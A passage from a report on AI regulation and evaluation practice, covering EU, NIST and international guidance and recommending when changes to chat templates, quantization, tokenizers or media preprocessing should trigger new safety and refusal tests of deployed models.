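The European Union comes closest to requiring tests of the deployed configuration, through its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code is optional. Companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

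The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle and stresses continuous assessment of safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes an appendix that requires evaluation methods to match the model's "expected use context". A refusal test run without the chat template used in deployment would arguably not meet this requirement. But the summary's examples are computing time, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, and do not include tokenizers, image resizing or audio resampling.

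The US standards agency NIST published a draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as a set of voluntary practices for developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI bodies, including the EU's, then built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

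The network's guidance warns that quantization, engine bugs and misconfigured chat templates can degrade a model in ways that barely show in average scores. The network asks evaluators to make test conditions as close to real use as is practical, record the host and any known serving details, and save the model's inputs and prompt templates. It also asks them to run a small trial and investigate if the results differ substantially from the developer's published scores.

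However, the guidance mainly covers capability tests, explicitly excludes refusal tests, and has no instructions for image or audio preprocessing. Comparing capability scores is a poor substitute for measuring refusals, as the results for Llama on Ollama and for Qwen1.5-MoE showed.

According to Gringras, the safety benchmarks in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, come from direct API calls. An app that adds its own system prompt, resizes screenshots or removes old messages uses the model in a different configuration from the one tested. The Future of Life Institute's review of 2025 models credits developers with adapting their dangerous-capability tests, for example by allowing flexible token limits in tests of hacking skills. These changes help show what a model can do at its best, but they don't show whether the live service prepares inputs the same way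 the test did.

### Which changes should trigger a new test?

Nobody can test every combination, since five engines, four levels of precision, three chat templates and six image sizes already make 360, which would take 360,000 requests at 1,000 prompts each. But a company only needs to test the combinations it serves, and there may be just two or three. It should test each as a whole, because the effects of separate changes don't simply add up, as the two faults in Ollama showed.

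Kadadekar recommends checking quantization first, then batching with the exact model and engine, and unusual mixtures of requests last. That study did not examine templates or images, where some of the effects in other experiments were much larger. Taken together, the evidence suggests priorities like these:

| Change | First check | When to rerun the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, system prompt or special tokens | Compare token numbers | After any unexplained difference, and after every deliberate change |
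| Tokenizer version | Compare token numbers, including odd text | If ordinary requests change, or if the service handles much of the affected text |
| Image size limit or resizing method | Compare pixels | If small text or objects matter, or if an agent clicks on coordinates |
| Audio codec or sampling rate | Compare the audio reaching the model | Always for deepfake detectors |
| Medical scanner software | Compare scores before and after | Always, since the threshold may need recalibration |
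| Engine, quantization or number of experts | Paired test on borderline requests | If more outcomes change than in repeated runs of the old setup |
| Host | Endpoint test | Before the first use, and after an alarm |

Testers can make the quick checks more sensitive by using borderline requests, which a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. When Kadadekar repeated the first batching experiment on a subset selected for such requests, automatic scoring found changes in 1.68% of safety prompts instead of 0.51%. But these prompts are much harder than typical requests, so testers can't use them to estimate the failure rate in live use.

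How much testing to do depends on the size of the possible harm as well as the size of the change. A photo app can reasonably rely on an input comparison and an occasional test. For an agent that can delete files or a model that might help someone build a weapon, a full safety test after every major change is easier to justify, along with regular tests of the live service in case the host changes something without notice.

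Developers who release a model's weights could make this testing easier for hosts by publishing a small set of difficult inputs with the correct token IDs, along with safety prompts and the results from their own service. A host could compare the tokens in seconds and run the prompts in an afternoon. Moonshot already does something similar for tool calls and image questions, and could add refusals to the same checks.
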